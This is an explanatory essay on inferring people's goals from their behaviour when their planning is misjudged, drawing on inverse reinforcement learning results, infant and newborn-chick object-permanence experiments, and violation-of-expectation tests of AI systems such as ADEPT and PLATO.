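Here Q(s, a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a in situation s, if she acts as well as possible from then on. The sum runs over all the actions b open to her. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she takes the best action. The formula builds in the expectation that people make mistakes, but less often make the ones that lose more reward.

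With two options, it reduces to

ln[P(wait) / P(cross)] = β × [Q(wait) − Q(cross)]

Suppose that when a car is four seconds away, a man waits 88 times out of 100. The log odds of waiting are ln(88/12), or about 2. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that waiting is worth 2 units more to him than crossing. Assuming β = 0.5 gives 4 units, and assuming β = 2 gives 1. The counts fit all three values of β equally well.

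A wrong β stretches or shrinks every difference between the man's options in the same proportion, so the error is harmless if the observer only wants to rank them. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is also the only error in the Boltzmann model that still allows the inferred reward to rank every possible policy correctly. But a vehicle that weighs the man's delay against its passengers' needs the size of the difference.

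Comparisons between people also depend on the assumed β. Suppose a child at the same kerb waits only 62 times out of 100, which makes the left-hand side about 0.5. If the observer assumes β = 1 for both of them, the child seems to mind the danger a quarter as much as the man does. But she may mind it just as much and have a β of 0.25. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the fixed level of noise and models a person who is still learning to act optimally. That suits a child better, but it still requires an assumption about her planner.

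Mistakes that always go in the same direction distort the inference more. A pedestrian who thinks cars are travelling at half their real speed might step out 88 times out of 100 when the gap is too short. The left-hand side is now −2, so for every positive β the observer will infer that he prefers a near miss to waiting. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model can still identify the best behaviour under many patterns of noise, as long as the person takes the best action most often in every situation, which this pedestrian does not do. The simpler assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no error.

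An observer who knows about a person's bias can sometimes use it to infer what the person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent near a hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which one that is. An over-optimistic human takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

### Learning the planner from data

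One response to the harm done by assuming the wrong planner is to learn the planner as well as the reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Their opening example is a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An assistant with the wrong theory of her bias might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she can do it again.

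A real person's reward function cannot be observed directly, so the team used simulated demonstrators that moved around a 14-by-14 grid containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned optimally, two gave too much weight to the near future, and one planned only a few steps ahead. Of the other two, one was overconfident and one underconfident about where its moves would lead. Each of the six also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate how a demonstrator planned, and the researchers then searched for the reward that led the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They scored each method by giving the inferred reward to an optimal planner and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the planner collected.

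Because of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the team had to add assumptions. Both of the team's methods assume that a demonstrator plans the same way in all similar tasks, which the team admits is a strong assumption about people. The first method also uses the true reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. The second uses no true rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so the network starts by imitating an optimal planner and then adapts.

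| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal demonstrator | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner from a near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner without that start | 2.6% |

Without the near-optimal start, the method had no way to distinguish a demonstrator who seeks a reward from one who avoids it. Yet it predicted actions better than the version with that start. For the optimal demonstrator on grids with rearranged walls, it predicted 72.4 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 63.6 per cent for the other version. A system can therefore predict people's actions well and still be almost entirely wrong about what they want.

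Learning the planner also reduces accuracy, because a network only approximates good planning. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from about 87 to 98 per cent. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, but the figures in their appendix are more mixed. Across the six demonstrators without noise, the exact algorithm averages about 96 per cent and the first learning method about 87. Across the six noisy ones, the averages are about 48 and 92 per cent. Building in the planner worked better when its assumption about the demonstrator was roughly right and much worse when it was wrong. The networks date from 2019, and newer ones may plan more accurately, but they would still need the extra assumptions.

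### How far a small error can mislead

A nearly correct planner does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the orders are opposite. Almost all pairs are close to 0.5 apart. A planner includes a discount rate, which sets how much less a person values a reward for each step of delay. If the assumed rate is even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

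Different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a pedestrian can cross a road in one go or stop at a traffic island. We can change any reward function by adding 95 points for reaching the island and subtracting 100 for crossing the second half from there. If she multiplies rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay, the 100 counts as 95 when she reaches the island, so the changes cancel out. An observer who assumes 0.95 therefore cannot tell from her behaviour which of the two reward functions she has. But if she multiplies by 0.94, the 100 counts as 94, so the island route gains a point, which may be enough to change her choice.

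The same problem arises if the observer is slightly wrong about where a person's actions lead, and the observer can also be wrong about which actions were available. If the vehicle assumes the woman could have used a zebra crossing that is actually closed, it may infer that she dislikes zebra crossings. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studied such errors, and Skalse and Abate describe the effects as catastrophic in some cases.

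Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, so a single problematic pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate the guarantee, even if the pair is unrealistic. Few pedestrians, for example, would value reaching a traffic island at 95 points and leaving it at minus 100. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might restore some guarantees, if the designer can do it without excluding the true one, but the exclusion would be another built-in assumption.

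Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a tiny bias that causes a large error, but only by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happened to record. Under milder conditions they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the planner

The planner error is the average divergence between the choices the planner predicts and the person's actual choices, and c is a positive constant from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. Some simple navigation problems violate this condition. In tests on grids and a lunar-landing game, which included demonstrations by real people, small errors in the planner did not cause large errors in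 the inferred reward.

These results are less reassuring than they look. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function best fits the data, which sets aside much of the ambiguity. They also compare reward functions by the distance between their parameters, but Skalse and Abate point out that two functions with very similar parameters can still rank policies in opposite orders. Improving the planner probably improves the inferred reward in ordinary cases, but the bound covers only an average, so it offers little protection in rare cases.

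### Whether language supplies the missing assumption

People at kerbs constantly infer one another's intentions, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone. Much of this shared understanding is now written down. Language models train on text in which people state what they want and explain each other's mistakes, so a vehicle might learn from that text the missing planner, meaning the model of how people act on their goals.

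But speech is also behaviour, so a policy that covers everything the woman does includes what she says. The second planner in the table could make her say the opposite of what she wants. If she says she is waiting for her sister, the vehicle can infer her goal from this only by assuming that people mostly mean what they say.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about records of a person's past. If someone leaves the same record in two possible worlds but prefers different actions in each, a procedure that uses only the record will choose in the same way in both. It will therefore be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the record is. Reliable statements of preference, interventions, or good reasons to rule out one world can distinguish between them, but the record alone does not establish which statements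 are reliable.

At a kerb, it is often easier to test what a pedestrian wants than to ask her. If the vehicle slows down early, a woman who wants to cross will usually step out, and one who is waiting for her sister will stay where she is. Slowing down can distinguish between these everyday explanations, but not between the three pairs in the table, because each pair already specifies what she does when a vehicle slows down.

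Text can still help a lot. A sentence that explains why somebody stepped into the road links the action to a goal, much as the known rewards did in Shah and colleagues' first method. A model could learn from enough such sentences how goals and mistakes usually combine to produce behaviour. The designer then has to assume only that people's explanations of each other are mostly right, which is much simpler than a theory of every human bias.

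This approach still assumes that the data describe people's goals correctly. That was true in the simulations, where the rewards were known, but explanations in text are opinions and can be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and that people report their own values differently when the order of the questions changes. Small children also write almost none of these explanations, though their mistakes at the kerb may matter most.

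The same ambiguity arises when developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that many different reward functions can explain the same choices. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests testing learned rewards against cognitive models of how people infer goals from actions and words. That seems sensible, but someone has written assumptions about how people plan into each of those models.

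A language model used to infer people's goals may add quirks of its own. According to *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), several models made economically coherent choices but often weighted identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions changed. This finding concerns the models' own choices, not their judgement of people, but an engineer using such a model to interpret pedestrians would want to check that rewording the question does not change the answer.

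The vehicle may not need to settle on one explanation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI agent might still take, given what an observer cannot determine about its model of the world. At the kerb, this would mean planning for a woman who has misjudged the vehicle's speed as well as for one who is waiting for her sister. The designer still has to build in or teach some assumption about people, because without one the vehicle would have to plan for every possible action in any situation it has not yet seen.

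## Evidence from infants and newborn animals

If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, people who read each other's intentions must start with some assumptions they did not learn from observation. Infants are the natural subjects for studying these assumptions and early expectations about objects. A five-month-old can't say what she expects, so psychologists have to infer it from what she does.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants younger than about nine months do not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just watched somebody cover. He concluded that a hidden toy no longer exists for them. But getting the toy requires an infant to combine two actions, lifting the cloth and grasping the toy, and infants only start combining actions like this at about nine months. A younger infant might know where the toy is and still be unable to get it.

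### Measuring surprise by looking

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, avoided this problem by measuring how long infants looked. Infants who see the same event many times habituate, looking at it for less and less time, and then look longer at something new or surprising.

The infants first watched a wooden screen swing up from the floor and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, usually until each infant's looking time had fallen by half. The experimenters then placed a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two events. In the possible event, the screen rose until it reached the box, at 120 degrees, and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, then returned to reveal the box still in place. To create this illusion, the experimenters used two identical stages and a one-way mirror,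 so that changing the lights replaced the stage that held the box with an empty one.

Parents wore glasses that blocked their view, and the observers who timed each infant's gaze could not see the events. The 21 infants, who were five months and 12 days old on average, looked longer at the impossible event. A difference this large would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. The infants had already grown used to the full swing, so if they cared only about new movements, they should have looked longer at the short one.

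Infants might just enjoy a bigger swing, so the researchers tested another 22 with the box beside the screen, out of its path. These infants had no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) later found the main result in four-and-a-half-month-olds, and in the three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated quickly.

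The drawbridge experiment tests object permanence and solidity together, because the full swing is surprising only to an infant who expects the box both to still exist and to block the screen. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, tested continuity and solidity in other ways. In one experiment, four-month-olds repeatedly watched a ball drop behind a screen and then saw it on the floor. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor, dropped the ball again, and revealed it on either the shelf or the floor. Infants looked longer when it was on the floor, which it could have reached only by passing through the shelf, even though they were used to seeing it there. Infants of two and a half months also looked longer when a rolling ball appeared to have passed through a barrier.

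The same infants did much worse with gravity and inertia. At four months, they did not look longer at a ball that had apparently stopped in mid-air. In *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, Kim and Spelke (1992) showed infants videos of a ball rolling on a slope. Seven-month-olds looked longer when the ball slowed down while rolling downhill or sped up while rolling uphill, but five-month-olds did not. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found that six-month-olds expect a hidden object to follow an unbroken path but do not expect that path to be smooth.

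This unevenness may be evidence that infants do more than absorb the most common patterns. They see things fall every day, so if that were all they did, they should expect objects to fall about as early as they expect them to be solid. But nobody has counted how often infants see each pattern, and they also see many objects that stay up because somebody is holding them.

### Reaching hands and jumping circles

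Amanda Woodward adapted habituation to test expectations about agents. In her 1998 experiments, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. She then swapped the toys' positions. In one test, the hand followed its old path and grasped the new toy, and in the other, it followed a new path to the original toy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy, which suggests that they had encoded the person's goal and not just how her arm moved. They did not show this pattern when a rod, rather than a hand, touched the toys. Five-month-olds gave similar but weaker results.

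György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues (1995) tested whether infants expect agents to act efficiently. Twelve-month-olds watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. After the experimenters removed the barrier, the infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump than when it took a straight route. Another group had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way, and these infants did not look longer at the jump. A later study found the effect at nine months but not at six.

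The table shows how the four experiments distinguish a violated expectation from a merely unfamiliar sight. In each experiment, infants looked longer at the event in the middle column.

| What infants saw repeatedly | Test event with a familiar movement or position | Test event with a new movement or position |
|---|---|---|
| Screen swings through 180 degrees | Same swing, through the hidden box | Shorter swing, stopping at the box |
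| Ball falls to the floor | Ball on the floor, below a new shelf | Ball on the shelf |
| Hand reaches for one toy | Same path, other toy | New path, same toy |
| Circle jumps over a barrier | Same jump, no barrier | Straight route |

Expecting agents to act efficiently is an assumption about what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. Infants who assume that agents take short routes can infer an obstacle from a detour, or a goal from a path. They may, however, connect the action, the goal and the obstacle without thinking that the circle wants anything. The experiments also used agents that made no mistakes, so they do not show that infants expect people to misjudge things, as a child behind a van might.

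Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up, look equally at both events in Woodward's test. Some psychologists therefore concluded that infants learn about goals from their own actions. But *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) found that three-month-olds could learn what a particular person was reaching for. After watching her reach for the same object in different places, they expected her to reach for that object. After watching her reach to the same place for different objects, they expected her to reach to that place. On this account, very young infants assume that a reach has some goal and learn from experience which goals are common.

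### Core knowledge and the evidence against it

Spelke explains these results with her core-knowledge hypothesis. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) propose that children build new skills and beliefs on a small number of separate systems. They reject both a single general-purpose learning system and a large collection of special-purpose ones. Each core system has its own principles. For objects, Spelke's 1994 account lists cohesion (an object moves as one connected whole), continuity, and contact (objects move each other only by touching). These principles do not guide early reasoning about number or psychology.

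People are both agents and material things, so the systems for reasoning about agents and objects have to overlap. *Five month old infants know humans are solid like inanimate objects* (2005) reports that infants accept that a person can start moving without being struck, but by five months they expect people to be as solid as inanimate objects.

Expectations that appear early are not necessarily innate. A five-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand hours and has seen many objects pass behind others. Some expectations also appear at different ages for different kinds of event, which suggests learning. When experimenters lowered a short cover over a tall object until the object was completely hidden, infants of nine and 11 months were not surprised, but 12-month-olds were. When they lowered a tall object into a short tube, infants did not notice anything wrong until 14 months. An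 infant with a general grasp of solid objects should have noticed both at the same age. A defender of core knowledge can reply that the principle is innate but infants have to learn which facts, such as height, matter in each kind of event.

Other critics suggest that infants may have looked longer at the full swing of the drawbridge because it was familiar. Infants sometimes look longer at familiar things, especially before they have fully taken them in. But young infants still looked longer at impossible events with hidden objects in later experiments that omitted habituation, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* describes other evidence that infants notice the violation itself. After 11-month-olds saw an object apparently pass through a wall or move between two screens without crossing the gap, they explored that object more than after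 an ordinary event and were more likely to learn a new fact about it.

*Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* used a stricter test, measuring how much infants' pupils widened when a screen opened on an empty space. The final image was the same whether an object should have been there or had already gone. The pupils of 18-month-olds responded to the missing object, but those of ten-month-olds did not. This conflicts with the looking-time results, unless pupil size is a less sensitive measure at that age.

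Looking longer at an impossible event also doesn't guarantee that a child will act on what they noticed. *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events* (Hood, Carey and Prasada, 2000) turned the shelf experiment into a search game for 153 two-year-olds. A hidden shelf now blocked the falling ball, but the children still looked for the ball where they had found it before. They were about 20 months older than the infants who had apparently noticed the same violation. Perhaps recognising a wrong outcome is easier than predicting the right one, or the early representation is too weak to guide a search. Similarly, a machine's high surprise score on a video of a hidden child would not show whether the machine uses the expectation behind that score when it chooses a speed.

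The best-known failure to replicate an infant result concerns moral preferences. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a character struggling to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. When infants were offered the two puppets, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone tested this preference using animated videos, with advice from Hamlin, but only 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

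The ManyBabies consortium then repeated the hill test in 37 laboratories. Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that about half the infants chose the helper, as they would by chance. They conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or does not exist. However, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, found that 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that returned a ball than at one that took it away. They also cite a meta-analysis that still found an overall preference despite the failed replications. But when the puppets had acted out of character once, the infants no longer reliably told them apart. Such a preference would be of little use for judging real people, who are rarely consistent.

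A liking for helpers is closer to a motive than an expectation, so these failures do not directly affect the findings from Woodward's reaching hand or Gergely and Csibra's jumping circle. But they show how far a small study can overstate an effect, and the drawbridge study was also small. None of the consortium's first four projects tested object permanence. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) write that testing more infants would not settle what a long look means, because surprise, interest, confusion and preference can all produce one. The consortium's fifth project is studying why infants sometimes prefer the familiar and sometimes the new, which bears directly on the drawbridge dispute.

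### Rethinking innateness

The most sustained alternative to innate concepts came from researchers who built neural networks. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and colleagues distinguished three things that genes might specify. The first is representations, which in a network are the strengths of individual connections. The second is architecture, such as the types of unit and how the layers connect. The third is timing, such as limiting a learner's memory at first and letting it grow. Elman and colleagues thought that architecture and timing were strongly constrained but that innate representations were rare in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. As evidence, they cited experiments in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and cells there came to respond to visual patterns.

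Experiments with neural networks also suggested how an expectation about hidden objects could develop gradually. Yuko Munakata, James McClelland and colleagues (1997) trained a small network to predict its next visual input as a screen moved in front of an object. With training, its internal trace of the hidden object grew stronger. They proposed that a weak trace is enough to make an infant look longer, while reaching requires a strong one. This would explain why infants pass looking tests months before they search for hidden objects. On this view, object permanence develops by degrees, so there is no single age at which infants acquire it.

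Marcus replied in *Can Connectionism Save Constructivism?* (1998) that the successful models depended on representations their designers had supplied. He also argued that such networks did not generalise as children do. Training adjusted the connections to each output unit separately, so what a network learned about objects in one position would not transfer to a position where it had never seen one. Convolution solves this problem for shifts across an image, but designers build it in. His criticism applied to the small networks of the time, and researchers have since given versions of the infant tests to much larger ones.

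Part of the disagreement is over the word "innate". Few nativists claim that genes set individual neural connections. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, asks which knowledge emerges before children first encounter the things it is about. She separates this from whether the knowledge stays constant as they grow, varies between cultures or can change with effort. Her question has a clear answer in principle, but getting it from human infants would require controlling everything they see from birth.

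### Chicks in invented worlds

Newborn chicks need no parental care, so researchers can decide what they see from hatching. Chicks can also walk on their first day, and they imprint, meaning that they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Researchers can use this attachment to find out where a chick thinks the object has gone.

Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, hatched chicks in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move them into individual chambers without turning on a light. Each chamber had screens on two opposite walls and no solid objects. The food was grain, because a heap of grain does not keep its shape as an object does. For four days, eight chicks saw a red, three-lobed virtual object that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room, and nothing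 ever passed in front of it.

The tests began on the fifth day. When a chick approached its object, two virtual barriers rose from the floor, and the object moved behind one of them. During the next minute, all eight chicks spent more time near that barrier than near the other. In a harder version, a barrier slid across to cover the object and then carried it back to one side. Seven of the eight chose correctly. The chicks had never seen one thing hide another before the tests, so they could not have learned from watching hidden objects reappear.

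A second experiment put the expectation in conflict with experience. Four chicks grew up in a natural world, where the object always reappeared from behind the barrier that had hidden it. Four others grew up in a world where it always reappeared from behind the opposite barrier. In the tests, all four of these chicks went to the barrier where the object had disappeared, like the chicks from the natural world. A flexible learner should have picked up the second rule, which was just as predictable as the first and which these chicks had seen thousands of times.

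The chicks behaved much like a learner with a hard constraint, or with a prior so strong that thousands of contrary cases barely shift it. Their behaviour also shows that such a constraint can lead to errors, because they searched in the wrong place for the world where they grew up.

These findings call for caution because they come from a preprint and four chicks per world is a small sample, even with more than a thousand trials for each bird. A chick might also follow a simpler rule, such as going to the spot where the object was last visible. That rule would explain the second experiment without any belief about where a hidden object is. It would not explain the sliding barrier result, although a chick drawn to whichever barrier had just moved would pass that test. An earlier experiment by Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara (2011) is harder to explain with such rules. They gave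 chicks a choice between two screens, only one of which had the right height or slant to hide their object, and the chicks tended to go to that one.

The chicks' expectation also depends on some experience. Chicks reared with objects that visibly jump from place to place have impaired object permanence. Wood and colleagues suggest that much of the preparation happens before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the developing retina, and each wave is a connected patch that moves along an unbroken path, like an object. Neurons strengthen their connections according to the timing of their signals, so they could learn from these waves to expect lasting, continuously moving things. This expectation would be innate in Spelke's sense because it precedes any contact with objects, but the brain would still have learned it from data it generated itself. Wood and colleagues did not test this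 explanation on the chicks.

Controlled rearing also allows a fairer comparison between animals and machines. According to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), machine-learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to recognise objects, whereas chicks can do so after seeing a single object from a limited range of angles. However, a chick that moves around for days receives many unlabelled images of that object, at different sizes and positions.

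Justin Wood's group has since trained networks on simulated versions of this experience. For *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), they recreated the chicks' chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what a moving agent would see, and used the images to train vision transformers. These are general-purpose networks with fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks. The networks learned by treating views close together in time as related and, like the chicks, came to recognise the object from new angles.

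*A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Object Recognition* (2023) reported less encouraging results for artificial agents that had to control their own movement as well as learn to see, with a form of curiosity as their only reward. The agents developed something like imprinting, but most recognised the object only from familiar angles, while nearly all the chicks recognised it from new ones. Neither study tested hidden objects. Together, the studies suggest that a chick's visual experience contains enough information for a fairly general network to learn to recognise objects, but that an agent that has to gather its own experience may need more guidance.

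### A crude detector that directs learning

One source of guidance is a preference about what to look at. Vallortigara and colleagues (2005) hatched chicks in darkness and showed them moving points of light, as if small lamps were attached to an animal's body and legs. On first sight, the chicks preferred to approach points that moved like a walking animal. Both a hen's movements and a cat's attracted them. In a later study, chicks with no visual experience preferred a red shape that suddenly changed speed to one that moved at a constant speed. The preference disappeared when an obstacle hid the moment of the change.

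In a farmyard, most of what walks or speeds up by itself near a newly hatched chick is its mother or siblings. A chick that prefers to approach such things will therefore soon learn what its mother and siblings look like, even though neither preference includes much information about hens.

Mark Johnson and John Morton proposed a similar account of how infants learn about faces. Johnson and his colleagues had shown newborns simple patterns on paddles within about an hour of birth. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a pattern with facial features in the right places than one with the same features scrambled. This tendency declined in the second month, before infants became skilled at recognising faces.

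Johnson and Morton proposed that infants respond to faces using two systems. The first, which they called Conspec, is present at birth and responds to little more than dark patches in the positions of two eyes and a mouth, which keeps the infant looking at faces. The second, Conlern, is in the cortex and learns the details of faces from what the infant sees. Johnson and Morton drew on studies of chicks, in which damage to one part of the brain prevented a bird from imprinting on a particular object but left its general preference for hen-like shapes intact.

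Later experiments suggest that the first system may be even cruder. Newborns also prefer patterns with more elements in the upper half, even when the patterns look nothing like a face. If this bias is enough to draw infants to faces, they don't need a face detector, because the patterns it picks out in their everyday surroundings are usually faces.

Johnson co-wrote *Rethinking Innateness*, and his account is compatible with both sides of that debate. Something specific is present at birth, as nativists expect, but the detailed representation comes from experience. An engineer could copy this by using a simple motion detector to choose which footage a network trains on most. The designer would have to specify very little, and a mistake in the detector would not determine what the network finally learns. The weakness is that the detector relies on its surroundings to contain the right things.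 Wood's chicks, for example, grew attached to a red, three-lobed shape because their chambers contained nothing better.

### From animals to machines

Researchers who want to build expectations about objects into AI can point to chicks as an example of a brain that starts out expecting objects to persist and learns quickly from there. Wood and colleagues propose giving artificial networks a "prenatal" phase, in which the networks would train on simulated retinal waves and then lose some of their ability to change. They suggest this could make later learning more efficient, but have not shown that it does.

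Chicks need built-in expectations for reasons that may not apply to machines. A chick has to stay close to its mother almost as soon as it hatches, and by its fifth day it has had less than 100 hours of visual experience. A developer can train a network on more video than an animal sees in its lifetime before letting it control a vehicle. Natural selection also could only modify existing brains, while an engineer can replace a whole architecture. So although the chick's design works, other designs may reach the same expectations with more data and less initial structure.

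Animal experiments cannot test those alternatives, because researchers cannot remove a chick's inherited biases and then train it on a million hours of video. With networks, they can vary the starting structure and the training data separately. They can also measure surprise directly from a network's prediction error, whereas with animals they have to infer it from how long the animal looks.

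## Testing object knowledge with impossible events

Psychologists call the comparison of possible and impossible events a violation-of-expectation test, and researchers can apply it to a machine almost unchanged. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018) introduced the method for artificial learning systems. Researchers have since used it on systems with hand-coded physics and on networks that learned only from video.

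### From prediction error to surprise

Surprise in these tests is a number. If a system assigns probabilities to what it will see next, its surprise at a new frame x is

surprise = −ln P(x | all earlier frames)

Suppose a system gives a 95 per cent probability that a child is standing behind a van, and the van then drives away. If the child is there, the surprise is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05. If the road is empty, it is −ln 0.05, or about 3. Many video networks produce a single prediction with no probability, so researchers measure surprise as the distance between the predicted frame and the real one, such as the sum of the squared differences between their pixels.

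This distance includes everything the network failed to predict, so a possible video with a hedge blowing in the wind can produce more surprise than an impossible video of an empty car park. To cancel out such differences, researchers compare pairs of videos that match in everything except the violation. The system gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing at random would score about 50 per cent.

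A single pair of videos can still mislead. If a network predicts children badly, its surprise rises whenever one appears. It would then pass a test in which a child appears from nowhere, even if it had no expectations about hidden objects. Many test sets avoid this problem by using groups of four videos, as in this example.

| Before the van drives off | After the van drives off | Possible? | Final surprise of a network that predicts children badly |
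|---|---|---|---|
| Child walks behind the van | Child | Yes | High |
| Child walks behind the van | Empty road | No | Low |
| Nobody walks behind the van | Empty road | Yes | Low |
| Nobody walks behind the van | Child | No | High |

The network judges the last two videos correctly and the first two incorrectly, so it scores 50 per cent. Baillargeon and her colleagues had a similar reason for repeating their drawbridge experiment with the box beside the screen.

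### ADEPT: a hand-written physics engine

*Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) describes ADEPT, a system with most of its expectations about objects built in. Trained networks pick out the objects in each frame and estimate their size, position and velocity. ADEPT then reduces each object to a crude shape. Objects that can hide others usually become thin slabs, and all others, such as a toy rabbit or a bowling pin, become ellipsoids. Discarding this detail lets ADEPT handle objects it has never seen, but it may not detect when one object replaces another of similar size. Smith and colleagues point out that young infants also miss changes of shape.

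Bullet, a ready-made physics engine, then predicts where the shapes will go. ADEPT does not learn this engine, according to a reviewer's summary published by NeurIPS (2019). Bullet keeps an object in its scene when the camera cannot see it and makes solid objects collide, so object permanence and solidity are built in before any training.

ADEPT keeps many simulated versions of the scene, called particles, and after each frame gives more weight to those that predicted that frame well. If the simulation allowed only ordinary physics, children could not vanish, so an empty road behind the van would have almost no probability under any particle, and the method would fail. Smith and colleagues therefore let a simulated object appear, disappear or change velocity for no reason, with a very low probability. This makes object permanence a soft constraint, so violations do not have a prior probability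 of zero.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ADEPT has 100 equally weighted particles. In 99 of them the child is behind the van, and in one she has vanished. The van drives off and the road is empty. The 99 particles each give this frame a probability of 0.001, since the detector might have missed her, and the odd one gives it 0.9. The surprise is

−ln(0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 4.6

It would have been about 0.1 if she had been there. The odd particle now has about 90 per cent of the weight, so ADEPT records a large surprise and then treats the road as empty.

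Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight scenarios from infant research, including two versions of the drawbridge. The training videos showed a small set of objects that never collided, and all the test objects were new. ADEPT distinguished violations from ordinary events better than chance in all eight scenarios, about as well as human adults did. None of the comparison networks, which had no explicit representations of objects, did this.

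ADEPT shows that hand-written expectations can work in simple computer-generated scenes. The networks it was compared with dated from 2019, so their failure does not show that a learning system needs such expectations. ADEPT was also too slow to use in a vehicle. It took six or seven seconds to process one frame on a standard server, though nobody had optimised the code for speed. A vehicle travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers at least 50 metres in that time.

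### PLATO: separate objects, learned physics

Luis Piloto and colleagues built less into PLATO, which they published in 2022. It represents each object separately but has no physics engine. For each frame, the researchers gave PLATO masks that marked which pixels belonged to which object, and each object kept the same label throughout the video. One network compressed each object's pixels into a code of 16 numbers, for up to eight objects. Another network kept a memory for each object, computed how the objects affected each other, and predicted their codes in the next frame. The researchers turned the predicted codes back into an image and measured surprise as the squared pixel error.

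The researchers compared PLATO with a version that used a single code for the whole scene. This code had 128 numbers, as many as PLATO's eight object codes combined, and its network had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's. Both versions were tested on 5,000 groups of four videos for each expectation. The possible and impossible videos in a group contained the same frames and the same pairs of neighbouring frames, but in different orders, so a network could detect the violation only by using information from earlier in the video.

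| Expectation | PLATO | One code for the whole scene |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89.1% | 71% |
| Moving objects do not change direction without cause | 72.7% | 69% |
| Object permanence | 67.8% | 51% |
| Solidity | 71.9% | 50% |
| Objects keep properties such as shape | 65.6% | 49.3% |

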